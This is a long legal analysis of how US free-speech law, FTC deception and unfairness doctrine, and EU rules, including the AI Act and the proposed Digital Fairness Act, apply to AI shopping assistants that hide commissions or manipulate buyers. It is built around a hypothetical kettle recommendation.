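The closest precedents concern search engines, which also respond to a user's question. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a company complained that Google had lowered its ranking, and a federal court in Oklahoma held that search results "are opinions" about how significant websites are. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York ruled for a Chinese search engine accused of leaving out pro-democracy writing. The judge saw "a strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most lawsuits and regulation. ICLE argues that chatbot answers deserve at least as much protection. Both rulings came from trial courts, so other courts do not have to follow them.

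### Falsehoods, warnings and competition

The objectors add that false statements can still be protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to prosecute a man who had lied at a public meeting about receiving the Medal of Honor. The lead opinion rejected any general First Amendment exception for false statements, but left the government free to punish specific kinds of falsehood such as fraud, defamation and perjury. ICLE infers that the FTC could not treat an inaccurate chatbot answer as an injury in itself, and it approves of the agency's decision to base the draft on deception rather than unfairness.

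The objectors also deny that AI companies promised accuracy. ICLE quotes warnings from six providers. In their terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on an output without independently confirming it, and Google tells them not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. ICLE argues that a slogan like "truth-seeking" is puffery alongside such warnings.

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) supports the puffery defence with two examples. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by PragerU, a conservative video producer, over YouTube's statements about free expression. The court called lines such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" opinion or puffery. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency could not judge the slogan without judging the news.

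The last part of the argument is that competition will discourage bad advice without the FTC's help. ICLE points out that Google quickly revised its chatbot after a public outcry over ideologically charged false outputs. Szóka and colleagues add that anyone can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers.

Many of these commenters fear how an agency could use the power to judge accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the FTC telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They also warn that a future commission could use the same authority against answers about climate science or vaccines. The fear is reasonable when the agency would have to choose between accounts of history, but in the kettle case an investigator would only have to compare a sentence with a sales record.

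### When a reason becomes commercial speech

Advertising is also speech, and the government has regulated its truthfulness for decades. The Supreme Court gives commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, less protection than other speech. It set out the main test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Under that test, the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. The government may restrict speech that meets those conditions only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. The FTC can therefore forbid a misleading advertisement without satisfying the rest of the test.

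Much of the constitutional argument depends on whether an explanation is commercial speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail pamphlets that combined promotion with information about venereal disease. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they mentioned particular products and the company had an economic motive, though none of these features was enough alone.

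The kettle assistant's reply has all three: the shop uses it to promote a sale, it names a model, and the shop earns a commission on that model. A general-purpose chatbot that recommends the same kettle without payment also names a product, but its owner profits only as a newspaper does, by keeping readers satisfied, and that kind of motive does not make speech commercial.

The case for protection is weaker when the manufacturer pays for the advice. Even Szóka and colleagues, who consider the FTC's draft unconstitutional, accept that product advice based on "a hidden financial interest" may be deceptive. They compare it with undisclosed paid placement in search results, which the FTC has long treated as potentially deceptive. The search cases therefore do little to protect a sponsored chatbot, because a search engine's freedom to rank websites as it likes does not let it present an advertisement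 as an ordinary result.

Szóka and colleagues also criticise the draft for calling a company's motive irrelevant, arguing that speech without an economic motive is not commercial. If they are right, the FTC's theory is weakest against political slant and strongest against paid recommendations, which the draft barely discusses.

A company might mix its sales pitch with useful information, for example by explaining how kettles lose heat before recommending a sponsor's kettle. The Supreme Court gives full protection to commercial speech that is inextricably intertwined with other speech, but it does not readily find that the two are intertwined. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), it held that Tupperware parties in student dormitories remained commercial even though the sellers also taught home economics, because they could have sold the products without the lessons. A chatbot can likewise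 explain heat loss without recommending a sponsor's kettle.

*FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), which Szóka and colleagues cite against the draft, also helps distinguish advice from selling. Agora published a book that recommended a protocol for type 2 diabetes. A federal court declined to evaluate the book's medical advice, noting that the publisher neither sold nor had a commercial interest in anything it made claims about. But the court found that the book's advertising misrepresented the protocol as having nothing to do with changing one's diet and as scientifically proven to reverse diabetes in 28 days. Unpaid chatbot advice resembles the book's advice, but a sponsored recommendation differs because the chatbot's owner has a commercial interest in the product.

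### The ranking and the reason for it

*Moody* may give a shop some freedom to rank kettles by commission, but falsely describing how it ranked them is a separate act that editorial freedom does not obviously cover. A magazine can choose which kettle to praise, but if it says it accepts no payment from manufacturers, it is making a factual claim about its business. Szóka and colleagues themselves quote a 1945 Supreme Court decision holding that publishers must obey the laws that regulate business practices.

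*Moody* also covers less than the objectors suggest. The Court said it was not deciding about feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behaviour, and many product recommenders work roughly that way. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform's human owners express anything when they leave the decision to an AI system. A shop that deliberately raises a kettle's rank has made a human decision, but one about revenue, and the shop would have to explain what view that decision expressed.

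The opinion defence has a similar limit. "This is the best kettle" may be an opinion, like the rankings in *Search King*, but an assistant that adds a "because" also makes a factual claim about the ranking. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite, the Supreme Court declined to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinions, because an opinion can imply false facts. *Alvarez* does not provide the missing protection either, because its lead opinion recognised that the government may restrict lies told to obtain money.

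ICLE accepts FTC cases against false or misleading factual claims in advertising and marketing, provided the agency proves each element of deception. It is mainly concerned with claims AI companies make about their own products, but its reasoning also covers the assistant's explanation, because that explanation is marketing for the kettle. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

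### What a warning about errors leaves out

Accuracy warnings can help a company in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned its user about its limits. The user was also sceptical and soon established that the story was false. Such a warning is good evidence against a claim that the company promised perfect accuracy.

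The disclaimer "Outputs may not always be accurate" is a poor answer to a complaint about a hidden commission. It covers errors, but doesn't disclose that the recommendation was partly based on the commission. The shopper can guard against errors by checking the kettle's capacity and boiling time on the manufacturer's website. She may find that both are correct, but she won't learn there that two other kettles ranked higher before the shop counted its commission.

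The warnings ICLE quotes cover errors, offensive content and professional advice, but not payment. ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim. They are especially unlikely to cure an express claim, because a reader who accepts that machines make mistakes still has no reason to think that the explanation "because it best fits what you asked for" omits the role of payment.

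The puffery defense protects only part of what an assistant writes. Szóka and colleagues quote a court's description of puffery as a claim that is not "specific and measurable". "A brilliant little kettle" fits that description, but "boils in under four minutes" is too specific. "94% match" is also specific, though the shopper may not know what the number measures. If the system calculated 71% and displayed 94%, the company could hardly defend the larger number as puffery. If the system did calculate 94%, but by a formula that included the sponsor's payment, the arithmetic would be accurate and the dispute would be about what shoppers think "match" means.

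Competition also works less well against hidden payments than against visible mistakes. Google's users could see what was wrong with its outputs and complain. The kettle shopper receives a kettle that boils water, so she has no particular reason to switch shops. She might ask three chatbots for advice on an expensive purchase. But Szóka and colleagues undermine their own claim that people can easily compare answers when they suggest that so few people check what a chatbot tells them because they may be busy, lazy or not very invested.

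They also quote the FTC's 1980 letter on unfairness, in which the agency said it normally expects markets to correct themselves. But the agency made an exception for sellers who obstruct people's decisions, and concealing the reason for a recommendation could count as obstruction. Competition would still help if companies made promises about paid influence that outsiders could test, but that depends partly on someone enforcing those promises.

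### When the government can require a disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to say that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" and was reasonably related to preventing deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply this lenient standard to notices about abortion that California required certain clinics to provide.

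Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's draft falls on the wrong side of this line, because it would push a company to declare that it puts an ideology above accuracy. In Techdirt, Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic worldview and also promises to tell the truth. The government could not write a disclaimer saying whether Truthly's answers are biased or true without taking a position on Catholicism.

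A notice that a commission moved the kettle up the list raises no such problem, because it states a fact from the shop's own records. It concerns the shop's service and would correct a specific misunderstanding, so it resembles the notice in *Zauderer*. An order to print "this assistant is not designed to give you the best answer" would be easier to challenge, because it would make the shop condemn its own product and take a position on what the best answer is.

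The three groups suggest that a law could instead require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Those instructions already exist, so publishing them would not make a company say anything new. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some level of disclosure. Publication would expose an instruction to praise sponsored kettles, but it would not reveal that the kettle shop applied its commission in a separate ranking program before the language model wrote anything.

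### What courts have said about chatbots

No court appears to have decided whether a sponsored chatbot recommendation is commercial speech. The best-known ruling on chatbots and the First Amendment came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had exchanged intimate messages with a companion chatbot for months. The defendants compared the chatbot characters with those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

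The ruling was narrower than the law firm's title makes it sound. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) explains that Conway left the question open for a later stage of the case and let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

In the defamation case *Walters*, the judge applied the rules that protect publishers from public figures' lawsuits, which implies that she was treating ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's words. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI tools (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck must still prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the possibility.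 *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his unusual attempt to do so using what the chatbot allegedly revealed about its maker. The FTC would not face this problem in a deception case, because it does not have to prove intent.

More rulings are likely. A California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October a widow suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, most injury claims will probably fail unless the output meets the demanding test for inciting violence, according to an analysis from the think tank AEI.

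Treating machine explanations as speech would weaken deception cases about selling much less, because advertising is already accepted as speech. Dobson Santiago argues that courts should stop asking whether a machine can speak and instead consider the rights of the people who read its output. He relies on *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices because buyers had a strong interest in the information. The same decision allowed states to ensure "that the stream of commercial information flow cleanly as well as freely". A shopper's interest in product advice is therefore also a reason to stop sellers from making it misleading.

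### Section 230

Internet companies often defeat lawsuits with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects a shop when a customer posts a false review. Section 230 is a poor fit for the assistant's explanation, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. The shop's own system, not a customer or manufacturer, wrote the sentence about the kettle.

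A company could argue in its defence that a language model only rearranges other people's words. This is more plausible when an assistant quotes a manufacturer's description or a customer's review and identifies the source, but weak when it writes a new reason for a particular shopper. Even Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" is Amazon's own statement, although it summarises what customers did. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the defence would not cover AI-generated content, but this was a remark, not a ruling. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reports that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases.

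Fentonmiller accuses the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, of being inconsistent about who is responsible for AI text. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the agency acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, and he later led the agency in cancelling the order. But Rytr supplied a tool that its customers could misuse, while the kettle shop uses its assistant to address its own customers. Ferguson took a firm view of the second situation in September 2026, when he said that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

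### Explanations from least to most protected

The list below runs from the explanations the government can regulate most easily to those the First Amendment protects most strongly. Courts have not ruled on most of these examples, and the middle of the list is the least certain.

1. A seller's assistant gives a false, checkable reason for buying, such as "ranked first because it fits your needs" when a commission decided the ranking.
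2. A seller's assistant makes a specific claim without grounds for it, such as "94% match" or "boils in under four minutes".
3. A general-purpose chatbot recommends a product because a sponsor paid, and hides the payment.
4. A chatbot recommends its owner's other products as if it had no interest in the sale. Nobody has paid for the answer, but the owner profits if the user follows it.
5. A seller's assistant gives a true reason to like a product without saying how the system chose it, such as "you might like this kettle because it has a temperature dial". This is commercial speech, but the government would have to show that it misleads people.
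6. A seller's assistant offers vague praise, such as "a brilliant little kettle".
7. A general-purpose chatbot gives unpaid product advice that turns out to be wrong. The company remains answerable for false claims in its own marketing.
8. A chatbot explains why it favours one answer about politics, religion or history, and nobody has paid to influence it.

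## The case for rules against manipulation as well as deception

A careful shop could rewrite its assistant's reply so that nothing in it is false. Suppose the kettle shopper mentioned that she drinks green tea and that her old kettle embarrassed her in front of guests. The assistant tells her that the $90 kettle has a temperature dial, which helps with green tea, and a steel finish that guests tend to notice, and that the $55 kettle boils water. These statements are all accurate, but the $90 kettle still moved from third place to first because of the commission, and the assistant used her embarrassment to sell it.

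Some lawyers and philosophers think the law needs a rule against manipulation because a rule against deception may not cover replies like this one.

### Selling space next to a reason

Sellers can profit from true explanations. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes an "explanation platform" for lenders, employers and universities that make automated decisions about people. Whenever one of them explained a decision, advertisers would bid in an instant auction to advertise beside the explanation. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python, and a company that teaches Python would pay to advertise next to that explanation.

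The applicant could benefit. Few organisations give consumers such explanations today, and the paper suggests this is partly because nobody has found a way to earn money from them. But it also warns that an employer paid for its explanations has a reason to change them. One risk it names is the "spam explanation", which includes unnecessary features to raise its market value. The explanation is supposed to state the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If the employer writes "Python and a project management certificate" when Python alone would have been enough, two groups of advertisers can bid. The sentence is still true, since an applicant with both would have got the interview, but she may pay for a certificate she didn't need.

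The employer may not even have to pad the explanation. Often any one of several small changes would have reversed a decision, so several explanations are accurate, and the employer could show the one that attracts the highest bid.

### Meaning, purpose and effect

Whether deception law covers an accurate reply depends on how it identifies deception. Klass (2012), in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*, distinguishes three methods. Interpretive laws prohibit untrue statements, so a court has to work out what someone said and whether it was true. Purpose-based laws target acts intended to deceive. Causal-predictive laws target anything likely to cause false beliefs, regardless of its meaning or purpose.

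An interpretive law can reach beyond a statement's literal words. Klass draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to say as much as the conversation requires. In one case, a company buying an oil storage facility from Texaco asked repeatedly about leaks, and Texaco told it about one. A federal appeals court held that this answer could imply that Texaco knew of no others. Similarly, if the shopper asks "Why this one?" and hears only about the dial and the finish, she can reasonably infer that nothing else important determined the choice. If the $55 kettle has a dial too, the comparison also falsely implies that it lacks one.

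But the shop can avoid these implications by mentioning both dials and by listing the kettle's attractions without presenting them as the reason for its ranking. A law that relies on interpreting what an explanation implies would then provide little basis for finding this one deceptive.

A purpose-based law might still apply. Klass's example of concealment is an old English case in which a ship owner said nothing false but deceived a buyer by keeping the boat afloat to hide its rotten hull. Klass also describes misdirection, which means arranging facts so that people draw the wrong conclusion. The flat sentence about the $55 kettle would be misdirection if the shop had told the model to describe cheaper rivals dully so that shoppers would think less of them. Investigators can read such an instruction, so the purpose behind a steered assistant's wording is easier to prove than a salesman's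 purpose.

Many shops would never instruct a system to describe rival products dully. They might reward it for revenue, and training could then produce dull descriptions of rivals because these help sell more expensive kettles. The shop's purpose would be to sell. Klass argues that nobody can conceal something by mistake, or even recklessly. A ship owner who left his boat in the water because the dry dock was full would not be concealing its hull.

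The causal-predictive method avoids this problem, and Klass classifies much of the FTC's consumer protection work as causal-predictive. In one study, the agency gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and tested their understanding. It concluded that the existing forms failed to inform people, but it did not find that the forms were false or that anyone had intended them to confuse. If a copy test showed that the kettle reply led many shoppers to believe that fit alone had decided the ranking, the reply would be deceptive in its effect even though it was accurate.

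Klass's main reservation is that this method works only on things that recur in much the same form, because studies are expensive and need repetition. He contrasts mass advertising with the case of Audrey Vokes, a widow whose dance school flattered her for sixteen months until she had bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. Nobody could recreate that relationship in an experiment. A chatbot that writes each explanation for one person, after weeks of conversation, looks more like the dance school than like a mortgage form. But unlike with a dance teacher, investigators can run the same system thousands of times, with and without the commission, and compare what it writes.

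All three methods concern false beliefs. But suppose the shopper knows about the commission and has read and understood both product pages. She may still spend another $35 because the assistant reminded her of her guests, which may be objectionable but is not deception.

### What counts as manipulation

In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo starts from an older observation that sellers profit from common weaknesses in human judgment. A price of $9.99, for example, sways almost everyone a little. Calo argues that companies with detailed records can also learn how each customer departs from rational self-interest, then approach that customer at the moment and in the way most likely to work. The remark about guests fits his account closely, since the assistant found the weak point from what the shopper said.

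Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as a hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. They describe persuasion as open, because one person offers reasons or incentives and the other weighs them. Coercion is open too, but leaves no acceptable alternative. They argue that a manipulator exploits a weakness in a way the target doesn't notice, and that deception is one means of doing this. A rule against manipulation would therefore cover more conduct than a rule against deception. Under this definition, the hidden commission counts against the kettle shop. The remark about guests is harder to classify, because the shopper can see it but may not realize that the system selected it for its effect on her.

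In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein treats an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The temperature dial engages that capacity, because a tea drinker can ask herself whether she would use it. The appeal to embarrassment engages it less. These definitions can give different answers. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet hides nothing, so Susser and his colleagues have little reason to call it manipulative, but it might be manipulative under Sunstein's test.

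A long-standing objection is that sellers still can't tell where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Most advertising appeals to something besides reflection, and a word like "sufficiently" gives a company's lawyers little guidance. Sunstein himself cites the difficulty of defining manipulation as a reason legal systems rarely impose a general ban on it.

Defenders reply that consumer law already relies on vague standards, including "reasonable", and that courts make them more precise case by case. They are right, but that process is slow, especially in a field where companies usually settle. A more practical approach is to ban specific techniques. Lawmakers can also require something besides manipulation, such as serious harm or a conflict of interest, so judges don't have to decide exactly how much an influence bypassed someone's reflection. American and European law contain versions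 of all these approaches.

### Testing the kettle for unfairness

The nearest thing the United States has to a general rule against manipulation is its ban on unfair practices. The ban can apply to a reply that misleads nobody if the reply causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The first difficulty is proving injury. Suppose 10,000 people buy a kettle through the assistant each year, and replacing neutral replies with sponsored ones raises the share who choose the $90 model from 20% to 35%. The sponsored replies then move 1,500 buyers, who together spend an extra $52,500, and their combined losses cannot exceed that sum. They also get a better-equipped kettle, which some of them will be glad to have. In a deception case the altered choice counts as injury, but here the FTC would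 have to show that people ended up worse off. The statute doesn't list bypassing a shopper's judgment as an injury, though a philosopher may say that the shop wronged her by doing so. In 1994 Congress also barred the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

An assistant that steers a borrower towards a mortgage with an interest rate half a percentage point higher, however, may cost her thousands of dollars, so a few hundred borrowers would be enough for a substantial case.

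The shop would argue that the harm was avoidable because the $55 kettle was one click away with its price displayed. That is a good answer to the complaint about guests, since the shopper could read the remark about them and discount it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the commission, because she had no sign of that influence and so could not guard against it. She was also using the assistant to avoid comparing every kettle herself.

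The FTC would then weigh the benefits. An assistant saves people time, and commissions may pay for it. But the shop could keep those benefits and disclose the commission in one sentence at almost no cost, so hiding it is hard to justify. An order to stop appealing to shoppers' feelings would cost more and be difficult to write.

The agency has applied unfairness to software design before. In 2022 it accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of using a confusing button layout that led players to buy things by accident, and the company agreed to pay $245 million to settle the case. The kettle shopper's situation is different because she chose her kettle, while those players had not agreed to their purchases. The FTC's 2026 draft on AI accuracy relies on deception and doesn't resolve whether steering could also be unfair.

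### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, including both the kettle shop and the company that built the shop's language model. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only when several conditions are met.

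The system must use a subliminal technique, which works below a person's awareness, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. A reply in plain text is not subliminal. Whether it is purposefully manipulative depends on the questions that divide the theorists, although an instruction to mention whatever embarrasses the customer would be strong evidence that it is.

The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. The distortion must lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The shop's own sales experiments could show this for shoppers as a group, but not for any individual shopper.

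Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The kettle case almost certainly fails this test. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, harm can be financial, and its severity, scale and reversibility all matter. An extra $35 for a kettle the buyer can return is a small, reversible loss to one person. The Act does mention harm to a "group of persons", so a lawyer might add up the losses of a million shoppers. But its preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices, if otherwise lawful, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

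Article 5(1)(b) targets systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique. An assistant that picked out people in debt and persuaded them to take ruinous loans could violate it even if everything the assistant wrote was true. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* notes that an official EU help desk has said both bans may be relevant to the design of AI agents, which act on a person's behalf as well as giving advice. Article 5 thus addresses serious harm and leaves ordinary selling to consumer law.

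### European consumer law, now and planned

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require proof of significant harm. It is generally enough that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. A trader who hides the commercial purpose of a message may be guilty of a misleading omission. British law, which grew out of the directive, works similarly. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of consumers who are misled into buying something because nobody told them that a seller had paid the agent to promote it.

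The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A 2019 amendment added to that list the practice of showing search results without clearly disclosing payments made specifically for a higher ranking, and its preamble says that such a payment can be an increased commission. This comes closer to covering the kettle example than anything in American law. The regulator wouldn't need to prove what shoppers believed or that the reply was inaccurate. The shop would argue that an assistant's recommendation is not a "search result", and a court could go either way, although the shopper did type a request and receive a ranked answer.

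The remark about guests is harder to bring under the directive. The directive prohibits aggressive practices, including undue influence, but undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure, and one sentence about a steel finish applies little pressure. A general clause also prohibits conduct that falls below professional diligence, the standard of care and honesty expected of a trader. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes updating that standard so that a company would breach it by exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability or the imbalance of knowledge between them, which would bring Calo's concern within the statute.

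On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the list of banned practices. Christoph Busch, a German law professor quoted in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years.

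Article 10 is the most relevant to explanations. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, which Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* suggests may cover AI sales agents on online platforms. But that wording applies only to such platforms and excludes practices that consumer law covers, whereas Article 10 would apply to every trader with a website.

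It is uncertain whether the "interface" includes the words of an explanation, since the drafters evidently had buttons and layouts in mind. According to Dolejš's Czech trade press report, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the proposed act would add ten manipulative designs to the list of banned practices, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A chatbot can do either in a sentence, and it would be odd if a shop could lawfully use a chatbot to say what it could not put on a button.

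Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe two smaller changes in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Continuing to use a service would count as a decision about a transaction, so an assistant that kept someone talking could come under the rules before she bought anything. Vulnerability could also arise from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age. The circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, so a recent bereavement might qualify but embarrassment about a household appliance would not.

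The proposal also contains the first EU rules for software that makes contracts on consumers' behalf. As Dolejš describes them, a consumer would have to choose whether to approve every purchase, only certain kinds, or none. The rules also include a duty to provide information, which is meant to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents". These articles cover systems able to act with legal effect, so they probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that only recommends a kettle, but they would apply to one that puts the kettle in the basket and asks for approval.

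None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text, which would apply twelve months after it enters into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

Peters (2026), in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, put the technology industry's case against the Digital Fairness Act before the proposal's text appeared. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but complains that it relies too much on users to resist manipulation. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion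 a year in harm to consumers.

### Duties of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the relationship between the adviser and the person advised, so that nobody has to classify individual sentences. A lawyer or trustee owes a client loyalty and may not quietly put somebody else's interests first. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from using data or designing products against the interests of the people who trust them.

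Under such a duty, the accuracy of the kettle reply would not matter. The shop collected the shopper's needs and confidences to advise her, then based its advice on a commission. American law already treats some advisers this way. In *SEC v. Capital Gains* (1963), an investment adviser had been buying shares shortly before recommending them and selling once the recommendation pushed the price up. The Supreme Court held that he had to disclose this, even though his recommendations may have been sound, and that the government did not need to prove that he meant to injure his clients or that they had lost money.

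Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that a duty of loyalty to users would forbid. This conflict is serious for a free chatbot funded by advertising. A shop's assistant raises a further problem, because nobody expects a seller to be loyal to the buyer. The duty suits an assistant offered as the user's own adviser much better than one built into a store. Many assistants now do both jobs, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to treat them as advisers or as sellers.

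### Separating recommendation from promotion

Lawmakers could also remove the incentive to manipulate. An adviser who earns the same whatever the client buys has much less reason to slant the explanation. Since 2011, US federal rules have barred lenders from paying mortgage brokers more for arranging a loan on worse terms. The rules also forbid brokers to steer borrowers towards loans that pay the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. Britain went further with investment advice and, from the end of 2012, banned product providers from paying advisers commission for new retail recommendations.

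For the kettle shop, separation would mean that one program ranks products without data on commissions, and a language model explains the ranking without data on who has paid. The sponsored kettle could still appear in a marked advertising space. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements apart from ChatGPT's answers is a voluntary version of this arrangement. Inspectors could check the separation comparatively easily, by looking at what data each program receives instead of judging the tone of a paragraph.

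Separation would address paid steering, though imperfectly, and would not address manipulation in Calo's full sense. A ranking program that learns from past sales can come to favour profitable kettles even without commission data, because earlier promotions made those kettles popular. Separation would also do little about a company recommending its own products. And the explanation could still mention the guests, since a model without commission data may have learned that such remarks please people.

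### The case against broader rules

American courts would be a serious obstacle to any rule against true but manipulative explanations. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. The Court held that a state may not suppress truthful speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A tailored kettle explanation is much like a tailored drug pitch. Rules about commissions, disclosure and professional duties would be easier to defend in court, because they concern how a business is paid or what it promised to be.

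A vague rule would also change what companies write. A shop that couldn't tell whether the remark about green tea was helpful or exploitative might have its assistant list kettles and prices without giving reasons. Shoppers would lose the comparison along with the flattery, and they still wouldn't know about the commission. The rule might fall hardest on small shops, because large companies can afford lawyers to argue about the boundary.

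Rules against manipulation might also prohibit some persuasion that does people good. Klass describes an experiment in which two American utilities sent thousands of customers a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. The comparison appealed to people's wish to conform rather than to careful deliberation, and the researchers found that it could reduce energy use. The explanations that nudged people towards greener coffee and hotels worked in a similar way. A strict ban on exploiting psychological tendencies might prohibit both, and so might a ban that depended on whether the customer noticed the technique.

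The energy company was not paid to favour one answer while appearing to give another. Such a payment is easier to establish than how far a message bypassed anyone's reflection, which is a good reason to begin with hidden payments and conflicts of interest. The remark about the guests would then remain lawful in the United States, at least when a shop makes it openly and on its own behalf.

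## The case for a duty to give true reasons, and how truth can be tested

Under rules against deception and manipulation, a company can give whatever reasons it likes until somebody shows that they misled or exploited people. Some lawmakers and consumer groups would rather require accurate reasons from the start. The kettle shop would then break the law by giving the wrong reason for its recommendation, and nobody would have to prove how shoppers understood it. Duties like this already exist, mostly for decisions that deny people something important, such as credit.

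### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that turns down an applicant must give her the reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Congress expected the reasons to educate people, according to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. An applicant learns more from being told that a recent job change counted against her than from being told only that she fell short of the lender's standards.

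Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give its principal reasons and to be specific. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

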